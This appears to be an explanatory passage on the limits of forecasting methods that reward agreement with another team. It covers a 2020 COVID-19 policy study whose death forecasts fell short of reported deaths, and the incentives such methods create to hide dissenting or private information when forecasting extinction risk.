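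In a second study, two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters estimated in the summer of 2020 how many American lives each of 13 policies would save. The teams' rankings were very similar, with a correlation of 0.83. They also forecast total COVID-19 deaths, which could be checked:

| Year | Median forecast | Reported deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 280,000 | Just under 379,000 |
| 2021 | About 110,000 | Just under 317,000 by 29 September |

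The teams had agreed with each other, but their forecasts were inaccurate. Their policy rankings may still have been sound, since people can misjudge the size of an epidemic and correctly judge which policies would reduce it most. Later research supported some of the rankings, such as the low one for banning gatherings of more than 50 people. But the forecasters ranked a three-week stay-at-home order as the best single policy, and several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders. Of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey afterwards, seven said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief.

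Forecasts of extinction can't be checked against a death count, so a mistake shared by both teams would not be revealed that way. Suppose the true risk is 10% but most people on both teams believe it is 1%. A dissenter who believes the risk is 10% and reports it is penalised for being nine percentage points from the other team's median, but would get a perfect score by reporting 1%. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock acknowledge that agreement between teams is "no guarantee of truth". Narayanan and Kapoor add that later forecasters can now easily copy the published medians from the 2022 tournament.

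The Forecasting Research Institute found that the participants in that tournament who best predicted other people's views also gave lower estimates of extinction risk. They may have had better judgement, or they may have held more typical views, which would have let them predict others well by assuming that others thought as they did.

The method also discourages people from using what only they know. Karger, Monrad and colleagues suggest large teams as a remedy. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding some piece of information, there is a 0.5% chance that all of them miss it. A large team helps when the information is in an obscure article, but not when it is a company secret. An employee who had seen alarming results from an unreleased model would score best by ignoring them.
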